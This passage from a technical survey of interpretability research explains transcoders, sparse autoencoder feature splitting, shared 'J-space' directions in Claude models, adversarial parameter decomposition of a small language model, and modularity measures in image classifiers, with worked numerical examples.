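A cross-layer transcoder can describe a two-step mechanism as one step. Suppose layer 1 detects a word and writes a signal of size 1, and layer 2 detects that signal and writes a second signal of size 1. A faithful dictionary has a feature for each layer, and with λ and *c* both equal to 1, its sparsity penalty is 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. A single feature in layer 1 could write both signals directly. Its joined output direction has length √2, so the penalty is only tanh(√2) = 0.89, and the reconstruction is just as good. Training would therefore favor the second dictionary,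 even though it omits layer 2's dependence on layer 1. Changing the first signal in the original model would also change the second, contrary to the graph. The California swap guards against such errors because it changes the intermediate step in the original model.

Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, presents replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The public program *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs and runs interventions on models that already have trained transcoders.

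### Whether the features are the network's own parts

The Dallas experiments support the claim that the model's computation includes a step involving Texas, but they do not establish that the individual features behind that step are the model's own units. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells but warn against taking the comparison too literally, because features, unlike cells, are not well defined.

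One difficulty is feature splitting. A small dictionary may contain one feature for Texas, while a larger one may have separate features for Texan law, geography and music. Each narrow feature fits its own texts a little better, and if only one is active at a time, the sparsity penalty doesn't increase. The number of Texas features therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. One feature in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas, although the prompt is not about law. Splitting also makes it harder to tell when two prompts use the same mechanism, because different features may represent it in each.

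Larger dictionaries can also merge separate features into one entry. In the earlier example of superposition, three feature arrows lie 120 degrees apart. When A and B occur together, their sum is another arrow of length one, halfway between them. The sparsity penalty is 2λ if this sum is described as A plus B, but only λ if the dictionary has an entry for the combination. When two features often occur together, the training objective can therefore favour an entry for the pair, even if the network represents them separately.

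In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. When they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some could replace similar features already there, but others improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained one sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of another, and it broke many of them down into simpler features. A feature for Einstein, for instance, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

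Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested uniqueness more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same model, varying only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. An older autoencoder design with a penalty like λ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ produced more consistent features across runs than a newer one that keeps a fixed number of features active.

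The language model was identical in every run, so these differences must come from the autoencoders. If a network had one correct set of features and this method found it, the runs should have matched. The other 70% aren't necessarily wrong, because one run may have a general Texas feature where another has two narrow ones, and both can carry the same information.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Ameisen and colleagues view their own method similarly. They write that single-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, can replace the cross-layer transcoder and still produce useful insights, and they expect better methods to supersede it.

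This reply works well for claims about groups of features. The prediction that swapping Texas for California will yield Sacramento does not depend on whether the dictionary has one Texas feature or five. The reply works less well for claims about a single feature, such as the claim that the model represents something only there. Removing a dangerous ability, or checking that one is absent, requires claims about single features, and a feature that another dictionary lacks is a weak basis for them. A stronger test of the group-level claims would be to build graphs for one prompt from several independently trained dictionaries and check whether the same intermediate steps appear in all of them.

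### A space that many computations share

Anthropic's researchers have since found a set of directions without training a dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change to the residual stream *h* at layer *l* affects its final state, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand texts:

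*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*ₗ

Multiplying this matrix by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later.

The method uses no random starting weights, but the same activations can still be written as a sum of these directions in many ways, because there are more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore consider only sums of a few directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights, and call the set of all such sums the J-space. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

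This small share has a large effect on multi-step reasoning. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

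Gurnee and colleagues also measured the model's representation of each intermediate concept by a different method, then split that representation into the parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part, which contained most of the variance. When they kept the J-space contents fixed, swapping the outside part worked in only 6% of trials. The outside part thus seems to affect the answer mostly by changing the J-space.

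Many computations use the same direction. The same swap, replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction, changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was weakly present. They worked least well for number words, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the directions for number words don't match the ones it uses.

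The model's weights are consistent with such sharing. In the middle layers, perceptrons amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small group of attention heads copies J-space contents between tokens. When the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations, the model could report it 54% of the time with those heads intact and 9% of the time with them removed. Removing the heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

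A space that so many components use counts against one kind of modularity. If Claude had separate modules for capitals and languages, each with its own record of the country, altering one record should change the country for that module only. The France swap changes both the capital and the language because both depend on a common representation. In Simon's terms, the blocks are coupled through a channel that reaches most of the network.

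But a shared channel can also keep functions separate. After the swap, the model gives China's capital and China's language, so the operation that finds a capital still works when its input changes. Simon allowed the blocks of a nearly decomposable system to affect one another through a summary of their states, and the J-space, which has room for a few dozen concepts, could carry such a summary. That depends on how much the components also influence one another outside the J-space, where most of the variance lies.

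Some processing does not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model must therefore represent the language in at least two ways that researchers can alter separately. Likewise, removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, over a wide band of layers, brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice tests.

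This is evidence that two broad kinds of processing are functionally separate, but not that either divides into neat modules. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of self-contained modules with specific functions. They also cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space, and their directions cover only concepts with single-token names. In the early part of the middle layers, some features from sparse autoencoders were amplified even more strongly than the J-space directions, which the researchers take as a sign that their method only partly captures the shared space.

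## A small language model whose weights were split into components

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders divide a network's activations using a second network of a different design, but they leave the parameters that produce those activations undivided. Since 2025, a group of researchers including Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey has been trying to divide the parameters. In 2026 they did this for nearly all the weight matrices of a small language model.

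### Components that add up to the network

A network's parameters, written in a row, form one long vector. For the first thermometer network it is (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1). A parameter component is a vector of the same length, and the components have to add up to the original:

(1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 1) = (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1)

One component holds the weights into and out of h₁, and the other holds those of h₂. With readings of 0.9 and 0.2, the h₁ component alone gives the right answer, 0.7, so the network doesn't need the h₂ component for that input. If the readings are swapped, it needs only the h₂ component.

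It isn't enough for the vectors to add up to the right total, because many other sets of vectors have the same sum. For example, two copies of (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have that sum, but one copy alone outputs 0.175 instead of 0.7, so the network would need both copies whenever the readings differ.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest description of some data is the best one. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but longer than necessary. They looked for components that add up to the network's parameters, using as few as possible for any one input and making each as simple as possible. They call the first property faithfulness. It is stricter than the behavioural faithfulness of a circuit because it requires matching the parameters, and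 different parameters can produce the same behaviour.

Components of this kind can cut across neurons and layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread across several layers, a single vector in parameter space can still contain all of those weights and no others.

### From gradients to random masks

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It keeps the *k* components with the highest estimates and trains their sum to reproduce the original output. Other terms in the loss keep the sum of all components close to the original parameters and penalise components that involve more directions or layers than necessary. On three toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew in advance, APD recovered those mechanisms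 with small errors. One network computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread each function over several layers.

APD was impractical for anything larger. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three faults. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. Someone has to choose *k* beforehand, and the method works only in a narrow range of settings. APD also relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when a part is actually removed.

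Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), appeared in June 2025. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A rank-one matrix is the product of two vectors, *UV*ᵀ. Its output lies along the direction *U*, in proportion to how far the input extends along the direction *V*. A rank-one matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns can be described by 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824.

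A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which matters for superposition. In the earlier example, two units represented three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. The matrix that maps the features to the units has these arrows as its columns, so it splits naturally into three rank-one matrices with one arrow each. Standard methods of factoring a matrix would give only two. When feature A alone is present, the matrices for B and C multiply zeros and can be removed.

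SPD also learns to predict how important each subcomponent is for a given input, instead of using *k* and gradient estimates of importance. It reduces the unimportant subcomponents by random amounts and trains the resulting network to give the original output. SPD recovered the mechanisms of all the APD toy networks and two harder ones. Another study used SPD to find induction heads in a toy transformer and to decompose parts of one layer of GPT-2 small.

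Random ablations proved too lenient a test when the researchers moved on to language models. A deliberate search could find ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the output worse than random.

### How the adversarial method works

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. They call the new method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

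*W* = *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the sum is always exact.

A separate network predicts the causal importance *g* of every subcomponent at every token. A value of 1 means that the output depends on having the whole subcomponent, and 0 means that any amount of it can go. Δ always counts as 0. This separate network is large. Its layer sizes imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model has, and nobody has interpreted them. The method does check its predictions, however, by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask:

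*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

Here *r* is a number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is 1 whatever *r* is. If *g* is 0, the mask equals *r*, so the subcomponent may be fully present, partly present or absent. The masked model then runs on the same text, and the method compares its predictions with the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different.

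Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network to lower a weighted sum of five terms:

- **Adversarial reconstruction:** the divergence when gradient ascent chooses *r* to make it as large as possible.
- **Stochastic reconstruction:** the divergence when *r* is random.
- **Importance minimality:** the sum of *g*ᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens, which favours using few subcomponents at a time.
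- **Frequency minimality:** a similar sum in which each subcomponent's *g*ᵖ is multiplied by log₂(1 + *s*), where *s* is the total of its *g*ᵖ over the whole batch.
- **Size of Δ:** the average squared entry of Δ.

The thermometer network shows what the frequency term is for. Its first weight matrix, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), has rank one. It computes *a* − *b*, then passes the result to h₁ unchanged and to h₂ with the sign flipped. One could leave the matrix whole or split it into its two rows, one for each unit.

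In a batch of 1,000 pairs of readings where each thermometer is higher half the time, the whole matrix is important 1,000 times and each row 500 times, so importance minimality gives both options the same penalty. The frequency term adds 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,967, for the whole matrix and 2 × 500 × log₂(501), or about 8,969, for the two rows. VPD would therefore favour the division into h₁ and h₂ over the signed difference. Both divisions reproduce the network exactly, so this preference comes entirely from the penalty.

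Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of the same problem in real decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the value they read was positive or negative.

### Why unused parts must be removable in any combination

Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2, so that its only parameter is 2, and its training inputs are 1 and 3. Someone proposes three components, with values 2, 2 and −2. They add up to 2, as they should. The proposal is that the network uses only the first component when the input is 1 and only the second when the input is 3. For an input of 1, the possible ablations give:

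| Components left in | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| First and second | 4 | 4 |
| First and third | 0 | 0 |

The second and third components cancel each other out. Removing both changes nothing, so this decomposition would pass a test that always removes every unused component, even though the real network has one mechanism that serves both inputs. Removing only one of them gives a wrong answer, so under the stricter rule both would count as important, and the decomposition would no longer appear to need so few components.

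Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme version, in which every training example gets a made-up component that reproduces the right output, and one more component corrects the total. This decomposition passes the lenient test on every example, but it is a lookup table that one could build without examining the network's weights.

The stricter rule also lets explanations of single inputs combine. If one set of components explains the output for one text and another set explains it for a second text, the two sets together should still give the right output for both. In the example they don't, because the first and second components together multiply by 4.

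### A model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a transformer language model with four layers and six attention heads per layer. They trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split 24 of its weight matrices into components but left out those that convert tokens to vectors and back, so the decomposition covers about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters.

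The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. At a typical token, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero, about 2% of the live ones. The second layer had only 848 live subcomponents, while the first and last had about 3,500 each.

The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on and Δ left out, and 2.84 with random masks. It was 2.94 when the researchers kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, and 3.02 when they kept only those above 0.5. A rise from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token from 6.7% to 5.3%.

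Such differences look small but take a lot of training to make up. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated how far through its training the original model was when it reached the same loss as each reduced version. It was 82% of the way through for the version with all subcomponents on, and between 8% and 27% for the versions with masks. The only comparable figure they found was 10%, for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Comparing this measure across models is risky because it depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

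A subcomponent belongs to one matrix, but a mechanism may involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group subcomponents that tend to be important together, using the minimum description length principle in an explicit form. For *k* groups, the cost of the description is

Σᵢ *s*ᵢ × (log₂ *k* + α × *r*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is the number of times group *i* is important and *r*ᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. Each use of a group costs log₂ *k* bits to name it, plus an amount for the material it contains.

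Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and that two subcomponents are important 100 times each, 80 of them together. If they are kept apart, their description length is 200 × (10 + α). If they are merged, the group is in use 120 times and the description length is about 120 × (10 + 2α), which is shorter if α is below 20. Whether the two subcomponents count as one part or two therefore depends on α, which the researcher sets. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and mostly interpreted single subcomponents instead of groups.

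### One attention pattern across several heads

The most useful results concern attention, which attribution graphs usually hold fixed. A head's score for the relevance of token *y* to token *x* is a product of a query calculated from *x* and a key calculated from *y*. Since the query and key matrices are sums of subcomponents, the score splits exactly into one term for every pair of a query subcomponent *c* and a key subcomponent *c*′:

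score = Σ (*V*_c·*x*) × (*U*_c·*RU*_c′) × (*V*_c′·*y*)

*R* is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The *U* vectors have a separate section for each head, so one pair can act in several heads at once.

Like many language models, this one has a head that attends mainly to the previous token. The head is in the second layer and gives that token about 60% of its attention. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important at more than 96% of tokens. The pair interacts strongly at short distances in this head and in others in the same layer. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query subcomponents made no visible difference. A study that used heads as its units, like the GPT-2 small study, would probably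 have attributed most of this behaviour to a single head.

Another query subcomponent responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs, but usually matters only if "it" or "there" came earlier. It works with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another mostly to "there", to help the model recognise phrases such as "it is likely" and "there is". The mechanism is crude and sometimes attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

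### Six subcomponents or a hundred and fifty

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. Six were enough when they switched off everything else. Four of them carry information about the princess forward to the next token, and two respond to the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

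The six components are easy to interpret, apart from one that responds both to female names and to scientific text. For "The prince lost", the search again found six components, and when the researchers ran that set on the princess sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts "his" unless something overrides it.

But the account is badly incomplete. When an adversarial search could choose which of the other subcomponents to leave partly on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six can produce the word on their own, but they can't stop the rest of the model from promoting other words. A set selected to withstand adversarial ablation kept the probability at 0.443, but it contained 150 subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain them all.

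They suspect that much published work on circuits has the same weakness, because it tests a circuit by replacing everything outside it at once. Another of their examples supports this. After "< u , v", the full model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. When they removed the subcomponents that write the second layer's attention output at that token, the probability fell to 0.015. In the reduced model, with everything else switched off, the same removal left the probability near 1. Under adversarial ablation, it fell to 0.021. Adversarial ablation therefore better predicted the removal's effect on the full model, though it tends to lower probabilities anyway, and this is a single case.

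### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If subcomponents are parts in Woodward's sense, it should be possible to change what one does without changing the others. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with one of six subcomponents in a third-layer matrix that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and almost nowhere else. They replaced its output direction *U* with the direction that promotes the letter "o". The subcomponent was still active at the start of an emoticon, but the model now tended to complete the emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

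Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the same matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the nearby tokens less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The hand edit needed no training examples, and they had used the subcomponent to find the examples for LoRA. They describe the task as cherry-picked, since they chose it because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents only for emoticons. The comparison shows that some subcomponents can be changed more or less independently, but gives little idea of how many.

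### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four perceptron layers with them at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under three ways of counting them. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer separately.

VPD lost its advantage when the researchers also trained the transcoders on the final output. The best transcoder then raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs instead contained the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. A transcoder that closely matched its layer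 should not be so sensitive to small changes in its input, so this counts in favour of VPD as a description of what the layers compute, even though it is less accurate than the best transcoder when the transcoders are tested as they were trained.

In a test of interpretability, a language model was shown several texts on which a part was active, plus one that didn't belong, and had to pick out the odd one. It did about as well with VPD subcomponents as with transcoders trained layer by layer, provided that importances below 0.1 were ignored. It did better with VPD subcomponents than with transcoders trained on the final output.

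VPD has a clearer advantage over transcoders in the number of parts it finds, which changes little when more are available. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once in a million tokens. The count of 9,972 used a different criterion. The number of active transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary, as expected from feature splitting. VPD discourages splitting a mechanism into narrow variants, because its adversarial and random masks switch the unused variants back on and degrade the output.

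A further check, which counted how many subcomponents in the largest VPD run matched each one in the smallest, is weaker evidence than it appears. Only 2.7% of the smallest run's subcomponents had more than one match, while 57% of the features in a small transcoder had several matches in a larger one. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions, but even between VPD runs of equal size, similarity to the closest subcomponent averages only 0.48. The 2.7% may therefore partly reflect how few subcomponents had any match.

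### Removing more than the method can withstand

VPD assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not to the same degree. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a network without this property could not be divided into separate functional units. Training pushes every subcomponent's importance towards zero, so the small number of active subcomponents is partly a product of the method. The better evidence is that the output is preserved when the rest are removed, which training did not guarantee. The method can also find that a part is in use nearly everywhere, as it did for the previous-token pair.

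The strict test is whether the output survives every combination of removals, and it doesn't. Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversarial search run for different numbers of steps and measured the divergence from the original model:

| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the tokens the original model would produce typically keep less than half their probability. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, removing only subcomponents that VPD had marked as unimportant makes the model's predictions match the original's much less closely than equal probabilities for every token would.

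Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. A model might have 100 unused circuits in superposition, half of which add 0.01 to some score while the other half subtract 0.01. Their effects cancel, so it seems fair to say that the model isn't using them. But an adversary can shift the score by 0.5 by removing only the 50 that subtract. A test with no limits on the adversary would therefore reject a decomposition that treats these circuits as unused, even though it is sensible. Bushnaq and colleagues limit the adversary by applying the same removals to a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise in one text.

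They haven't settled how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they suggest that the decomposition should survive the ablations someone might really want to perform. For instance, a person who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that are important only in biological texts, and would be unlikely to choose the exact combination that an adversary finds after hundreds of steps.

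This is reasonable for editing, but it weakens the claim that the other subcomponents play no part in an output. The noise argument also doesn't fully account for the results in the table, because the search already had to use the same removals for a batch of 128 texts. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is possible.

### Different runs find different parts

The researchers also ran VPD five times with different random seeds. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar one in another and averaged the cosine similarities:

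| Parts compared | Average similarity of closest match |
|---|---|
| VPD output directions (*U*) | 0.48 |
| VPD input directions (*V*) | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.61 to 0.81 |

Whole VPD subcomponents from different runs have an average similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training, so training does make the runs' results more alike. But every run decomposed the same language model weights, and 0.28 is far from finding the same parts. Grouping the subcomponents into larger components gave a similarity of only 0.32. The number of live subcomponents can therefore stay stable while the subcomponents themselves differ between runs.

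Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this. They think a network may not have one true set of mechanisms, and that many different decompositions may be equally faithful to it. They would rather have a faithful decomposition than a repeatable one. That preference is defensible, but it means they can't claim that VPD has found *the* parts of the model until some further criterion narrows the choice.

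Simplicity is the obvious candidate for that criterion, but the researchers say they lack a principled, general measure of it. They use rank and frequency of use as substitutes, and they included frequency because rank alone failed. Even a perfect measure of simplicity for components would leave a gap. VPD is designed to find a short description of the parameters in use, while the aim is a short description of the computation, including what happens when several subcomponents feed the same neuron. The graphs for the princess and the brackets show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular text, but they don't contain the functions that connect them, so nobody could calculate the model's next word from the graphs alone.

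## Image classifiers tested for modularity, and networks trained to be modular

Researchers using VPD assume that a network has parts and try to find them. Another approach is to measure how well a network divides into parts and compare the score with the one expected by chance. Researchers have done this mostly with image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to a class such as "seven" or "shoe".

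### The normalised cut

To measure structural modularity, researchers treat the units of a network as points and the weights as links. The strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight. For a division into two clusters, A and B, the cut is the total strength of the links between them, and vol(A) is the total strength of the links at A's units, so a link inside A counts twice, once at each end. The normalised cut is

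n-cut = cut/vol(A) + cut/vol(B)

Suppose four units form a chain with link strengths 5, 1 and 5. Dividing it in the middle gives a cut of 1. The links at the four units add up to 5, 6, 6 and 5, so each half has a volume of 11, and the n-cut is 1/11 + 1/11, or about 0.18. If the strengths are 5, 5 and 5, the cut is 5, each half has a volume of 15, and the n-cut is about 0.67, so this chain is less modular than the first.

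With more clusters, the score is the sum of one term for each cluster, the share of its link strength that leads out of it. A score of 2 for four clusters therefore means that, on average, half of a cluster's link strength leads out of it. Randomly dividing a large, evenly connected network into four equal clusters would give a score of about 3. A thousand units can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so researchers use spectral clustering, an algorithm that finds a good division from the eigenvectors of a matrix of the links.

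### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) applied this measure to perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The researchers trained them on small images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), then pruned them by gradually setting 90% of the weights to zero while training continued. They chose pruning because evolution may also produce modules under pressure to save connections.

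A low n-cut alone is weak evidence that training has organised the weights. A network with a few strong weights and many zeros can usually be divided without cutting much, even if its weights are placed at random. The researchers therefore made 320 copies of each network and shuffled the weights within each layer of every copy. In the chain, reordering the strengths to 1, 5, 5 raises the lowest possible n-cut from 0.18 to 1.05. If the arrangement made no difference, a trained network would have a lower n-cut than all 320 copies only about once in 321 attempts.

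| Images | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 copies | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were less modular than every one of their copies. Poor performance doesn't explain this, because the networks with dropout also got about 42% of new images right. Dropout made the networks more modular, although the researchers had thought it might make them less so, since a unit that can't rely on any particular neighbour has a reason to spread its weights over many of them.

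The differences are reliable but small. Even at the lowest average in the table, 1.73, about 43% of a typical cluster's link strength leads to other clusters, compared with around 60% in networks with random starting weights.

Pruning lowers the n-cut partly by creating zeros, which the shuffled copies also have. To test whether it also matters which weights are pruned, the researchers shuffled only the nonzero weights and left the zeros in place. These copies were more modular than fully shuffled ones but less modular than the trained networks, so both the pattern of surviving connections and the strengths that training gave them contribute to modularity.

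An experiment with random data makes the clusters harder to interpret. The researchers trained perceptrons on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks that memorised the labels had an average n-cut of 1.88, the same as the Fashion-MNIST networks without dropout, and all ten were more modular than their shuffled copies. Networks trained on 60,000 such images failed to learn the labels and were no more modular than their shuffled copies. Clusters thus seem to develop when a network learns something, even if the task, like memorising random labels, has no subtasks for the clusters to perform.

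*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the 2020 paper, extended the test to convolutional networks. These are the usual design for images and apply the same small filters all over a picture. Small convolutional networks trained with pruning were no more modular than their shuffled copies. A larger one trained on CIFAR-10 was typically no more modular than its copies unless training combined dropout with pruning. But six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, were reliably more modular than 99 of 100 copies.

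They also designed a task that divides naturally into parts. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process the halves separately and combine the results at the end. For comparison, other networks saw two images of the same digit and only had to name it. The networks that added were more modular relative to their shuffled copies than the comparison networks were, but their n-cuts were no lower. This only partly supports the idea that a network's wiring reflects the structure of its task.

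### Whether the clusters have functions

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters have specific functions. They compared a cluster's units in one layer with 19 random sets of the same size from that layer. A set is important if removing it harms performance, and coherent if its units respond to the same input features.

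The clusters were unusually important more often than chance would predict, but in some networks their average importance was no higher than that of random sets, which can happen when a few clusters matter a great deal and most don't. The clusters were reliably more coherent than random sets, but not with respect to the image's class, so there was no sign of separate clusters for classes such as shoes and shirts. These results support using the method to screen a network for groups of units worth examining, as Hod and colleagues recommend, but not much more.

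The clusters also depend on how similarity between units is measured. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped units by how they respond to inputs and, separately, by how they affect the output. In the first thermometer network, at most one of h₁ and h₂ is active at a time, so they never respond to the same change in the readings and are completely dissimilar by the first measure. They are identical by the second, because raising either one by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1.

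Lange and colleagues found little agreement between the two kinds of grouping in trained perceptrons, although different measures of the same kind usually agreed. Dropout again made the networks much more modular. A network can therefore score high for modularity on both kinds of measure without having a single set of modules.

### Masks for individual subtasks

All these methods group whole units. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that units are more like wires, which several computations can share while each uses its own weights. They therefore looked for modules among the weights.

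The method freezes a trained network's weights and learns a mask that keeps or deletes each one. It trains the mask on examples of a single subtask, with a penalty for keeping weights, until a small subnetwork that can do the subtask remains. Inverting the mask deletes that subnetwork and keeps everything else. If the network can then no longer do the subtask but can still do the others, the deleted weights served only that subtask.

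Csordás and colleagues looked for specialisation, where different functions use different weights, and reuse, where the network uses the same weights each time it performs the same function.

To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply modulo 100, with an extra input that specified the operation. Both operations used the same input and output units. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between, so the networks had specialised to some degree. With only the addition weights left, a feedforward network (one without loops) tended to add even when told to multiply. An LSTM, which processes its input over several steps with the same weights, tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations seem to have been less separate.

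To test reuse, they trained networks to compute both *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output units for each sum. A single adder could do both jobs. They then learned a mask for *a* + *b* and measured accuracy on both sums:

| Network | Weights kept | *a* + *b* | *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Mask for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | All the others | 20% | 94% |
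| LSTM | Mask for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | All the others | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time, so the networks had learned addition twice. Their parts were separable, but were divided by inputs and outputs rather than by the kind of operation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sending different numbers to one adder is hard to learn because the same weights have to both route and transform the data. Larger models may be better at this, since Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses some of its addition features outside arithmetic.

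In convolutional image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues used masks to find weights that mattered for a single class, and removing those weights sharply reduced accuracy on that class. This surprised them because such networks supposedly rely on features that many classes share. The clusters found by Hod and colleagues, by contrast, did not correspond to classes. The difference may mean that class-specific weights connect units used for many classes.

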